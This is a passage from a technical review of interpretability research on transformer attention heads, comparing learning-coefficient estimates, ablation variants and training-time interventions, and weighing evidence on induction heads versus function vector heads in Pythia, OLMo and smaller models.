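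λ̂ = nβ · (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at w\*)

where nβ sets how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. Without the pull, the average loss would be 1/(2nβ) for a loss of w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, which gives the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4.

To measure one head, Wang and colleagues let only that head's weights vary. They call the result a refined learning coefficient. They could also refine it by data, for example by measuring the loss on computer code instead of general text.

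Sampling takes far more compute than ablation. Wang and colleagues used 4 chains of 200 draws for each estimate, so 16 heads require 12,800 sampling steps per checkpoint, about a quarter of the number of steps in the whole training run. Ablating 16 heads takes 16 forward passes per batch. Hoogland and colleagues used 20 chains of 200 steps to measure the whole model. This took about 200 GPU hours for all the checkpoints they analysed, compared with about 6 to train the model. With fewer chains, sampling for each additional run took about 2 hours on Google's TPU chips, compared with 1.5 hours for training.

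The estimates of λ may also be inaccurate. The theory defines λ only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in the middle of training has usually not reached. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampler is not guaranteed to converge and that finding suitable settings can be resource-intensive. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 with carefully calibrated settings, and 157 ± 57 with settings carried over without calibration. Wang and colleagues accept that their values may be wrong but expect the order of the heads to be right.

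There is some reason to doubt even the order. Suppose the loss is a·w², where a larger a means a steeper rise. The true coefficient is 1/2 for any a. With a pull of strength γ, however, the estimate becomes

λ̂ = nβa / (2nβa + γ)

With the settings that Wang and colleagues report (nβ = 30 and γ = 200), the estimate is 0.48 for a = 100 but only 0.12 for a = 1. It therefore depends partly on how steeply the loss rises, which does not affect λ itself. This may help explain why the final order of the heads was also similar under the Hessian trace, a standard measure of steepness.

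### Where the coefficient and ablation disagree

Wang and colleagues describe the coefficient as a kind of ablation, because it measures how much the loss changes when a head's weights are disturbed in typical ways. It indicates how much detail the weights contain, rather than how much the model loses when the head's output is removed, so a very important head could still have a low coefficient. In this model, induction heads had low coefficients, and among the layer-1 multigram heads the coefficient tended to rise with the number of token sequences a head had memorised.

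The two approaches differ most on head 0:0. Its ablation scores set it apart for most of training, but its learning coefficient is much like those of the other layer-0 multigram heads, though somewhat larger. Both results are informative because 0:0 has an unusual role in mid-training, as its attention to spaces confirms, and ends up as a multigram head. The learning coefficient separates the current-token head 0:5 and the induction head 1:6 from the other heads more clearly than ablation does.

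The coefficient can also suggest what to look for with ablation. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly equal coefficients on general text, but 1:6 had a much higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that 1:6 had specialised in patterns common in code. When they mean-ablated each head, the tokens whose predictions worsened most without 1:6 did involve more punctuation and special characters than those most affected by the loss of 1:7.

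Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) later used this sampling on the same model to measure how a head affects the prediction of single tokens. In *Structural Inference*, they sample weights near the trained ones and check whether changes to a head that raise the overall loss also raise the loss on a particular token. If they do, the head probably supports that prediction, and if they lower the token's loss, the head probably works against it. The measure, called a susceptibility, is the negative of the covariance between the two changes in loss, so a negative value indicates support.

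Susceptibilities separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. They correlated very little with the change in each token's loss after ablation, so they can't substitute for ablation, but the low correlation does not show which measure describes the heads better. A single pattern shared by the heads accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in layer 0 and 99 per cent in layer 1, so the differences between heads lie in the remaining 5 and 1 per cent.

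Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed susceptibilities over four checkpoints, from step 900 to the end of training. They gave each token in its context a list of 16 numbers, one per head, and drew a two-dimensional map in which tokens with similar lists lie close together. Tokens that repeat an earlier pattern moved away from the rest as the induction heads formed. Spaces and line breaks formed a separate group, which the researchers attribute to a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting them. The maps looked similar in all four training runs. Testing a mechanism suggested by such a map still requires an intervention.

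### Blocking a component throughout training

Ablating a head at a checkpoint shows what the model uses at that moment, but not whether training needed the head to get there. The head might have helped another one form and then become unnecessary, or the model might have learned the same behaviour without it. To find out, researchers have to retrain the model with the head blocked from the first step.

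Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied a two-layer attention-only transformer. The model receives two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then must label a third image that matches one of the two. The labels change from one sequence to the next, so memorising them doesn't help. At first the model chose between the two labels at random. Then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed in the second layer.

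In the finished model, ablating the strongest of the eight heads in that layer lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, and ablating any other head made almost no difference. When Singh and colleagues instead ablated all the heads but one, the strongest head reached about 98 per cent accuracy. The other seven together did about as well. Single-head ablation had hidden this redundancy, and Singh and colleagues warn against relying on it alone.

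They then trained new models from the same starting weights, each with only one active head in the second layer. This experiment gave results that ablating the finished model could not have. Each of the eight heads learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full model did. The additional heads are therefore not needed to learn the task, though they make training faster. The order in which the heads learned alone only partly matched the order in the full model. The fastest head was the same in both cases, but the second to emerge in the full model was the third slowest when trained alone.

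The replacement value also matters less when a head is blocked throughout training. If the head outputs zero from the start, later layers never come to depend on a constant from it, so the main objection to zero ablation in a finished model doesn't apply.

Singh and colleagues also used the opposite intervention, called clamping: they supplied part of the circuit in perfect form from the first step and trained the model to learn the rest. A simple example shows why this can speed up learning. Suppose a, b and c all start at 0.1 and training minimises the loss ½(1 − abc)², which pushes their product towards 1. The slope for a has size (1 − abc)·bc, which is about 0.01 at the start. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. When all three have to be learned, the small value of each reduces the slopes for the others, which produces a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement.

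The induction circuit behaved similarly:

- Supplying only the attention pattern of a previous-token head hardly changed the course of learning.
- Supplying everything the first layer does shortened the sudden improvement from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000.
- Supplying everything needed to find the right label, so that the model had to learn only to copy it, removed the plateau entirely.

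Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts have to develop together: passing information from the preceding token, matching the current item with an earlier one, and copying the label. More kinds of character slowed the matching part and more labels slowed the copying part, and either change delayed the full circuit. Ablation at checkpoints on the plateau would not have separated the parts, because removing any part of a circuit that does not yet work changes little.

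Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, simplified a similar task so that they could list everything the model might learn. Their simplified transformer has two layers with one head each and starts with all weights at zero. Items and labels are random vectors, and rotating all the items together, or all the labels, leaves their distribution unchanged. The average gradient has the same symmetry, so each weight matrix can contain only a few simple patterns. Muşat and colleagues prove that 19 numbers, which they call pseudo-parameters, describe the weights throughout training, however large the matrices are.

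Only three of the 19 grew large in ordinary training. They correspond closely to the three parts that Singh and colleagues identified, and together they form an induction head. The other 16 could still have helped early on and then become unimportant. To rule this out, Muşat and colleagues held them at zero throughout training, and the induction head formed slightly sooner than before. The result is unusually clear, but the proof assumes zero starting weights, symmetrical data and gradients averaged over the full data distribution, none of which holds for a language model.

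If a structure still forms when a component is blocked throughout training, the model can learn that structure without the component. The component may still have contributed in the ordinary run, because the blocked model may have learned the structure in a different way. Each block also requires a new training run. For the 3-million-parameter language model, blocking each of the 16 heads in turn would take about 96 GPU hours, roughly half the time Hoogland and colleagues spent estimating learning coefficients. For large language models, even one additional training run is usually too expensive, so most studies of them ablate saved checkpoints.

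## Induction heads and function vector heads in Pythia models

Induction heads appear at one stage of training, and a new ability seems to come with them. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. Later ablations of larger models suggested that a different set of heads was responsible. The disagreement comes mainly from how the researchers measured in-context learning and has little to do with the value that replaced each ablated head's output.

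### The sudden rise of induction heads

Early in training, the models that Olsson and colleagues followed gained little from a long context. Their loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below their loss on the 50th. This gap grew to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and stayed there until the end. Prefix matching rose in the same window. Predictions of individual tokens also changed as induction would suggest. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after its earlier mentions but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

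Both changes might have a common cause. At this point the models may learn to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction possible along with other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. Instead of leaving an earlier layer to supply information about the preceding token, they let each head mix neighbouring keys directly:

new key at position j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

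Each head learns its own s, a number between 0 and 1. One-layer models now also improved suddenly, and two-layer models did so earlier than before. Induction is therefore enough to produce the improvement, although larger models could also rely on other mechanisms.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that model size has no significant effect on when induction heads begin to form. For a batch of B texts with C tokens each, they fitted

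training steps before the rise ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

The formula held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The Pythia models all trained on batches of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each, so the formula places the start of the rise near step 390 of 143,000 in all of them.

### Ablation with fixed attention patterns

The strongest evidence that induction heads cause the gain from context comes from ablations in 12 small models with one to six layers. Olsson and colleagues zeroed one head at a time at up to 200 checkpoints per model, using 10,000 texts for each measurement. Their main results come from a variant called pattern-preserving ablation:

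1. They ran the model normally and saved every head's attention pattern.
2. They ran it again with one head's output set to zero, and forced all heads to use the saved patterns.

When attention patterns are held fixed, later heads attend to the same positions as before, but the information they carry from those positions can change. In a model without MLP layers, fixing the patterns also makes each head linear, so ablating a head subtracts exactly the parts of the logits that passed through it, apart from a final rescaling.

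Pattern-preserving ablation shows little effect for heads that only influence where other heads attend. Suppose an induction head gives 0.9 of its attention to the right position when a previous-token head has marked it, and 0.1 otherwise. If full attention to that position would add 5 to the right token's logit, an ordinary ablation of the previous-token head lowers the logit by 0.8 × 5 = 4. A pattern-preserving ablation keeps the attention at 0.9, so the logit hardly changes, even though induction depends on the mark.

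In the small attention-only models, almost all of the gain from context came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. The main objection to zeroing is that it also removes the constant part of a head's output, but this matters less here. With attention patterns held fixed, the constant acts like the same bias at every position, so removing it should affect the 50th and 500th tokens about equally and largely cancel in the difference between them.

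Ablating most other heads increased the measured gain. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or from the context. When ablation damages the model's general knowledge, the context can improve predictions more, so the gain rises even though the model has become worse.

The evidence is weaker for models with MLP layers. Removing a head can shift the input of MLP neurons and disrupt them, even if the head had no meaningful role. In the six-layer model with MLPs, one induction head affected the gain in the opposite direction to the others. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They estimate that the compute needed to ablate every head grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model 1,000 times as large needs about 10,000 times as much.

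### Two scores for two kinds of head

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used ablations on larger models to compare induction heads with function vector (FV) heads. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as finding antonyms, that researchers can extract from certain heads. Adding it to the model's computation lets the model perform the task without useful examples in the prompt. The study covers seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B.

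The FV score comes from a form of activation patching. For the antonym task, an intact prompt contains ten pairs such as "hot" and "cold", followed by a new word. Yin and Steinhardt average a head's output over 100 such prompts. They then shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" may go with "short" and the prompt no longer shows the task. Finally, they insert the average into the run on the shuffled prompt:

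FV score = average of [p(y | z; m_t) − p(y | z)]

Here z is a shuffled prompt, y is the correct answer and m_t is the head's average output on intact prompts for task t. This is a restoring experiment that uses an average in place of the clean output. The average keeps what prompts for a task have in common and loses most of what is specific to one prompt, so a head that copies a particular word from the prompt will tend to score low even if the copying is useful.

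| | Induction score | FV score |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 50 random tokens and an exact copy of them | Ten examples with shuffled answers, then a question |
| Measurement | Attention from a repeated token to the token after its earlier occurrence | Rise in the probability of the right answer |
| Intervention | None | Insert the head's average output from intact prompts |

The comparison between FV heads and induction heads is uneven. Yin and Steinhardt choose FV heads by their effect on prompts with examples, then test both kinds of head on similar prompts. They choose induction heads by where the heads attend on random tokens, without checking the effect on the output. Olsson and colleagues also required an induction head to raise the logit of the attended token. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes but lowered that logit, and these would still qualify as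 induction heads by the induction score. Such heads are probably few, since Aoyama and colleagues found a high correlation between prefix matching and copying.

Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on 26 tasks and tested them on 19 others, which reduced the FV heads' advantage. The split guards against selecting heads that work only on the scoring tasks, but both groups of tasks use prompts with examples. A fairer test would select induction heads by their effect too, for instance by patching their outputs between different repeated sequences.

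### Ablating 1 to 20 per cent of the heads

Induction heads tend to be in the early-middle layers, and function vector (FV) heads slightly deeper. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by FV score had no heads in common. In the other five, the two sets shared 5 to 15 per cent of their heads.

Yin and Steinhardt conclude from this that induction heads and FV heads are mostly distinct. But zero overlap is weak evidence, because the sets are small. In Pythia-6.9B, the top 2 per cent is 20 of 1,024 heads, and two random sets of that size would have no heads in common about two thirds of the time. In Pythia-70M, it is a single head. The two scores are also correlated. In most models, the top FV heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction scores, and the top induction heads rank about as high for FV scores.

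In the main experiment, Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of each model's heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones and using averages over their task prompts. Few-shot accuracy, the share of right answers after ten examples, fell more when they ablated FV heads than when they ablated induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Ablating induction heads still did more damage than ablating random heads. As the number of ablated heads grew, the two curves came closer together.

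They suspected that the curves converged because the induction and FV sets increasingly contained the same heads, so they repeated the experiment without the overlap. When ablating induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2 per cent by FV score and took the next induction head instead. When ablating FV heads, they skipped the top 2 per cent by induction score. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating the remaining FV heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

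In earlier work such as *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), ablating induction heads significantly reduced few-shot accuracy. Some of the ablated heads may also have been function vector (FV) heads, which could have caused the drop.

However, exclusion makes the comparison more uneven. Heads with high FV scores have a measured effect on few-shot prompts, so leaving them out of the induction set removes the induction heads most likely to matter for few-shot accuracy. The small effect of the remaining induction heads is therefore partly a result of the selection. Leaving high-induction heads out of the FV set, by contrast, removes heads based on their attention, regardless of their effect. The experiment shows that a model can do these tasks without most of its induction heads as long as it keeps its best FV heads, but it doesn't show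 that heads with both functions contribute only through the FV mechanism.

Exclusion also cannot explain the whole difference. In the seven models without overlap, it has no effect when the researchers ablate 2 per cent of the heads or fewer, because there are no heads to exclude.

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with zeros and with the output of a different, randomly chosen head, and report that their findings held. FV heads therefore matter more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy under all three replacement values. Using another head's output is not the same as resample ablation, because that head may write in directions the ablated head never uses. If it runs on the same prompt, its output also carries information about that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt did not test resample ablation or patching from a matched prompt.

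### Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference

The ranking of the heads reversed when Yin and Steinhardt changed the measure. They calculated the same gain from context as Olsson and colleagues, averaged over 10,000 texts from the Pile, and called it the token-loss difference to distinguish it from few-shot learning. In models with 345 million parameters or more, ablating induction heads affected this difference more than ablating FV heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than ablating random heads.

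The reversal is also relevant to the uneven way the heads were chosen. Selecting heads by attention alone was enough to find some with a clear effect on one measure of in-context learning, so the small effect of induction heads on few-shot accuracy can't be explained simply by the induction score selecting useless heads.

A large effect may not show up in the difference between two losses. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th, a difference of 0.4. An ablation that raises both losses by 0.5 doesn't change the difference, while one that raises only the later loss, by 0.2, halves it. The second ablation looks far more important by this measure, even though it raises the losses less.

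Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found this pattern in a model with 3 billion parameters. They mean-ablated 9 per cent of the heads, with the same exclusion rule, and measured the loss at every position. Ablating FV heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then stayed roughly level. When they ablated induction heads, the increase grew with position. Ablating induction heads therefore reduced the token-loss difference more, but ablating FV heads raised the loss more, even late in the text.

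The two measures also diverge during training. In the models that Kapl and colleagues trained, few-shot performance improved while the token-loss difference declined, because predictions of early tokens improved more than those of later ones. Olsson and colleagues had found that the difference stayed roughly constant after the sudden rise, but warned that this did not mean the mechanisms stayed the same.

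The effect of ablation on few-shot accuracy also depends on model size. Ablating either kind of head had a similar effect in Pythia-70M, and ablating FV heads had a larger effect only in larger models. Olsson and colleagues could run ablations only in small models. FV scores show no clear trend with model size, so higher scores do not explain the growing gap. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have the highest maximum scores, and Llama 2, one of the largest models, has very low ones. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that strong FV heads may need many dimensions per head relative to model size.

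### From induction to function vectors during training

Yin and Steinhardt calculated both scores at eight checkpoints of the seven Pythia models to see when each kind of head develops. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Their scores rose sharply and then levelled off or declined slightly. FV heads appeared around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and their scores kept rising until the end of training.

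Early in training, the induction scores of many of the strongest FV heads rose at about the same time as those of the lasting induction heads, and nearly as high. Their induction scores then fell while their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from an FV head to an induction head.

They propose two explanations:

- Induction heads may be an early version of FV heads. The simpler mechanism gives the model a first way of learning from examples, and some heads later replace it with a more effective one.
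- FV heads may combine induction with another mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because its attention now serves several purposes, while it continues to perform induction.

Yin and Steinhardt favour the idea that induction heads are an early version of function vector (FV) heads. This fits the order in which the heads appear, the change of induction heads into FV heads but not the reverse, and the small effect of ablating induction heads at the end of training. It does not explain the FV heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. The alternative idea, that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism, explains why induction and FV scores are correlated. But it also suggests that FV heads without induction should matter less, and ablating those heads still reduced few-shot accuracy substantially.

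This history is based on scores at eight checkpoints. Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads only in the finished models, so they did not test whether the models relied on a head that later became an FV head for copying at step 1,000, or had stopped relying on it by the end of training. When a head's induction score falls, its attention has moved, but the head could still contribute to copying in ordinary text, where matches are often less exact than in a repeated random sequence.

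The FV score involves an intervention at each checkpoint, but it depends on how well the model can already do the task. If a model cannot yet do a task from intact examples, inserting a head's average output is unlikely to raise the probability of the right answer much. Low FV scores before step 16,000 may therefore partly reflect the limits of the whole model at that point. The induction score does not depend on the tasks in this way, so the gap of 15,000 steps probably overstates how much later the FV heads themselves began to change. Few-shot accuracy had already begun to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the FV scores rose. Either something other than strong FV heads supported this early improvement, or the FV score was slow to detect them.

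A head's score may also poorly predict its effect on a different measure. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied how well models' predictions match the time people take to read each word. They zeroed the attention weights of one head at a time in three small Pythia models and two GPT-2 models, at five checkpoints around the time induction heads emerged. In Pythia-70M after 2 billion tokens, ablating heads with higher induction scores tended to improve the match with one set of reading times (r = 0.7). But this was one of 200 correlations they calculated, using two head scores and four sets of reading times, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

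To find out whether FV heads need induction heads as a precursor, researchers would have to prevent induction heads from forming, as Yin and Steinhardt suggest. Aoyama and Wilcox did this for a different purpose in two-layer models. They added a penalty to the training loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ · (attention to tokens that followed an earlier match)

With the penalty, induction scores stayed near zero and the models gained less from context, as measured by token loss. This is causal evidence from training for the link that Olsson and colleagues proposed. Aoyama and Wilcox did not measure FV scores or few-shot accuracy, and two layers may be too few for FV heads to develop, so the experiment does not settle whether induction heads are a precursor to FV heads.

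### Tasks and architectures that depend more on induction

Yin and Steinhardt class 32 of their 45 tasks as abstractive, including translation and naming a country's capital. The answer to such a task is usually a word that is not in the prompt, so copying is of limited use. Induction heads matter more when the answer has to come from the prompt.

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested this in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In their few-shot task, each example is a list of 14 letters written twice, and the model has to repeat a new list. Ablating induction heads reduced performance more than ablating random heads in the Llama and Qwen models. The Mistral and Gemma models did not learn the task reliably. A function vector might make a model repeat a list, but because it is averaged over many lists, it can't supply the letters of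 a new one.

Bajaj and colleagues also showed the models 500 words in random order, followed by one word from the middle of the list. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the probability of the word that had followed it in the list fell from 0.0042 with one induction head ablated to 0.0002 with 100 ablated. In most models, ablating random heads increased this probability. They suggest that some other heads normally compete with the induction heads.

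*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an even larger effect on artificial token sequences that a model has to learn from the prompt. Zeroing all induction heads reduced the performance of two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

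Neither study excluded induction heads that also have high FV scores, so those heads could account for some of the damage. This is less of a concern for copying, because copying needs exactly the information that computing an FV score averages out.

The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on the architecture. Kapl and colleagues trained three models: an ordinary one, one grown from four layers by repeatedly duplicating layers from its middle, and one that ran a block of eight layers twice. In all three, ablating FV heads hurt few-shot performance more and ablating induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But when Kapl and colleagues ablated larger shares of the heads, removing induction heads hurt both measures more in the two unusual models than in the ordinary one.

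The few-shot ablations replaced a head's output only at the last token of the prompt and at the tokens the model then generated. The token-loss ablations replaced it at every position, using an average over ordinary text instead of task prompts. The few-shot ablations therefore left intact whatever induction heads do while the model reads the examples, and may understate how much the models rely on those heads.

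## Induction circuits whose heads change during pretraining

Some induction heads later turn into function vector heads, but a change in a head's attention does not show whether the model has stopped relying on it. Finding out requires ablating the head at more than one checkpoint. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed induction heads through training in three models and ran these repeated ablations in two of them. Some heads that lost the induction pattern stopped mattering for induction, while others still mattered.

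The three models are Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which were trained on about 0.3, 3 and 5 trillion tokens respectively. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has 64 small MLPs and uses 8 of them for each token, so about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time. Xu examined every head at up to ten checkpoints per model, spaced further apart later in training.

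### The attention screen and the ablation that checks it

The screen uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. In each, a random token A comes up once, followed by a random token B, and then again at the end. An induction head should attend from the second A to B. Xu measures this as

selectivity = (attention to B) / (1 / number of other positions)

The selectivity cannot exceed 255 under this formula, but Xu reports values of up to about 100 million for heads that attend to the preceding token, so the code probably divides by the attention measured at the other positions. With either calculation, a head that reaches the threshold of 50 gives B between a sixth and a fifth of its attention.

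Xu scores other patterns in the same way, including attention to the preceding token, to an earlier copy of the current token (a duplicate-token head) and to the first token of the text (an attention sink). Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with no information to move still has to attend to some token. By the end of training, 58 to 81 per cent of all heads in these models are sinks. Xu therefore tests every head for induction, even if it attends more strongly to the first token.

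To check that the model uses the selected heads, Xu also zeroes them together, before the output projection, and compares the result with a layer-matched control. The companion paper *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) gives the results for the finished models. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which B is the top prediction.

| Model | Induction heads | Accuracy before | Induction heads zeroed | Control heads zeroed |
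|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

Ablating the control heads in OLMoE did almost three quarters as much damage as ablating the induction heads. Xu's explanation is that their layers contain many other heads involved in induction. Results can also vary widely between control sets. Xu drew nine sets for a larger group of heads in Pythia 1B, and accuracy after zeroing each set ranged from 0.65 to 36.05 per cent. Zeroing random heads could therefore make the model nine times as accurate, and Xu could not find the cause.

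### Early heads and final heads

Most of the final induction heads passed the screen very early, but the first and final circuits shared few heads. Xu measures this overlap with the Jaccard index, counting heads instead of edges.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of final heads found by | 6 billion tokens (2%) | 10 billion (0.3%) | 41 billion (0.8%) |
| All final heads found by | 80 billion | 3,048 billion | 1,677 billion |
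| Overlap of first and final circuits | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Both results can hold at once, as in Pythia 1B. Xu's figures imply that five heads passed the screen at 6 billion tokens, including two of the three in the final circuit. The other three early heads later dropped out, and one new head joined. The early circuit therefore contained two thirds of the final heads, but only two of the six heads found in either circuit were in both.

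With so few heads, a single borderline head can change the overlap substantially. Head 5.7 (head 7 in layer 5), one of the three that dropped out of Pythia's circuit, ended close to the threshold, and counting it as a final head would raise the overlap to 0.5. Xu found overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100. The clearest changes are in OLMoE, where the selectivities of the two strongest early heads fell from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1.

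Xu's figures for OLMo 1B are inconsistent. Xu reports that at least three heads passed the screen at 23 billion tokens, that none later dropped out, and that the final circuit has three heads. But Xu also reports that the screen found all three only at the last checkpoint.

In the same screen, no head stopped being an attention sink, and the number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. The losses among induction heads are therefore unlikely to be just noise in the screen, but they may take a lot of training. In the companion paper, Xu followed a 124-million-parameter model for only about half a billion tokens after its training data changed from one collection of web text to another, and the same five induction heads passed before and after.

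### What happens when the lost heads are zeroed

Xu zeroed the heads that had lost the induction pattern, at the first checkpoint where the circuit appeared and again at the end of training. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column shows how many standard deviations the final result lies from the controls. Negative numbers in that column mean more damage.

| Heads zeroed | First checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Distance from controls |
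|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three early heads that became sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | not given | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE: early heads that lost the pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 | below 0 |
| OLMoE: 6.1 alone, now a duplicate-token head | not given | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE: 10.2 alone, now a sink | not given | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 | below 0 |
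| OLMoE: 3.15 alone, always a duplicate-token head | not given | −3.2 | −5.6 |

The Pythia result is the best evidence that a model can stop relying on induction heads, because Xu zeroed the same three heads at both checkpoints. The comparison within OLMoE, which Xu calls decisive, is weaker evidence. Head 10.2 had a selectivity of only 59 at the first checkpoint, and Xu did not zero it alone there, so it may never have mattered much. No other model in the study had an induction head that became a duplicate-token head.

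Xu argues that duplicate-token heads still matter because finding the earlier A is a step in induction. Head 3.15 supports this, since it never had the induction pattern but zeroing it removes most of the model's accuracy. In the usual account, though, induction requires only a previous-token head and an induction head. A duplicate-token head could contribute by passing on the position of the earlier A, so that another head can attend to the token after it. Path patching from 3.15 to the induction heads could test this, but Xu did not try it.

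All these results come from zero ablation. This probably matters little for the sinks, because a sink attends to the same position whatever the text. Its output should therefore be nearly constant, and mean ablation would change it even less than zeroing does. The effect of the duplicate-token heads is less certain. Some of the 3 points lost without head 6.1 or 3.15 may come from removing a constant that later layers depend on, so mean or resample ablation could give a smaller effect.

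### Two heads in Pythia-14M

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, ablated two heads throughout the training of Pythia-14M, a much smaller model with only 24 heads. Their results show in more detail how one head becomes less important as another becomes more important.

One study examined how a model separates the meanings of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the word and compared it with people's ratings of how related the meanings are. They scored the model by R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the distances explain. The model reached 0.15 by the end of training, compared with 0.64 for agreement between people.

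Rivière and Trott chose the first two heads in the third layer (counting from 1). In both, attention from the ambiguous word to the word before it rose at about the same time as R². Ablating head 1 lowered R² more early in training, and ablating head 2 lowered it more later in training. Ablating both lowered R² more consistently throughout. They tentatively call this pattern "passing the baton".

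Their "zero ablation" sets a head's query and key weights to zero but, unlike zero ablation elsewhere, leaves its output in place. Apart from any bias terms, all attention scores are then equal, so the head outputs an average of what it reads from every position up to the current one. In a second version, they replaced the query and key weights with those from training step 1. Both methods indicate that the heads matter, but the size of the effect differs. Ablating them lowered R² by 0.03 more than ablating two other heads in the layer with the first method, and by 0.05 more with the second.

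The change could mean that head 2 took over from head 1, or that the two heads became redundant. If they became redundant, head 1 would still supply the same information late in training, but ablating it would have little effect because head 2 would supply it too. Comparing the late effect of ablating both heads with that of ablating head 2 alone would help distinguish these explanations.

The heads also do different things. When Rivière and Trott changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", while head 2 attended mainly to "of". The later head seems to follow a simpler rule of attending to the word directly before the noun, which works in the original sentences because the deciding word is always there.

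The result may not carry over to larger models. In Pythia-410M, ablating six selected heads lowered average R² by only about 0.001 more than ablating matched controls, with no difference in the best layer. Nine further training runs of Pythia-14M improved at similar times, but the head that attended most to the deciding word was in the third layer in about half the runs and the fourth in the rest.

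### Sixteen heads before, during and after a transition

The size of an ablation effect is easier to judge when the best possible loss at each stage is known. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) describes such a task, designed for a four-layer model with four heads per layer. Each six-character string has K possible answers, and a two-character selector determines which is right. A model that ignores the selector can at best reach a loss of log K, while one that uses it can reach 0. The model's loss fell quickly to log K, stayed there for a long time and then dropped almost to zero.

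Sahasrabudhe zeroed each head at three points. The table gives the ablation scores in nats.

| | K = 10 (log K = 2.30) | K = 20 (log K = 3.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drop, strongest head | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| During the drop, head 0.3 | 1.41 | 1.72 |
| During the drop, other heads in layer 0 | 1.27 to 1.30 | 1.03 to 1.07 |
| After the drop, all heads in layer 0 | 3.13 to 3.65 | 3.28 to 3.69 |

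Sahasrabudhe concludes that head 0.3 is the first to specialise in passing on the selector. The evidence for this is reasonable at K = 20, but at K = 10 the other three heads in the layer are almost as important.

After the drop, zeroing any head in layer 0 makes the model worse than if it ignored the selector. With K = 10, losing only the selector need not raise the loss by more than 2.30 nats, but zeroing a head raises it by at least 3.13. The excess must come from losing information about the string or from giving later layers a misleading value, and zero ablation cannot separate these causes. Sahasrabudhe warns that zeros put later layers in unfamiliar states and leaves mean ablation to future work. Mean ablation could lower the scores after the drop and change how the four heads rank during it.

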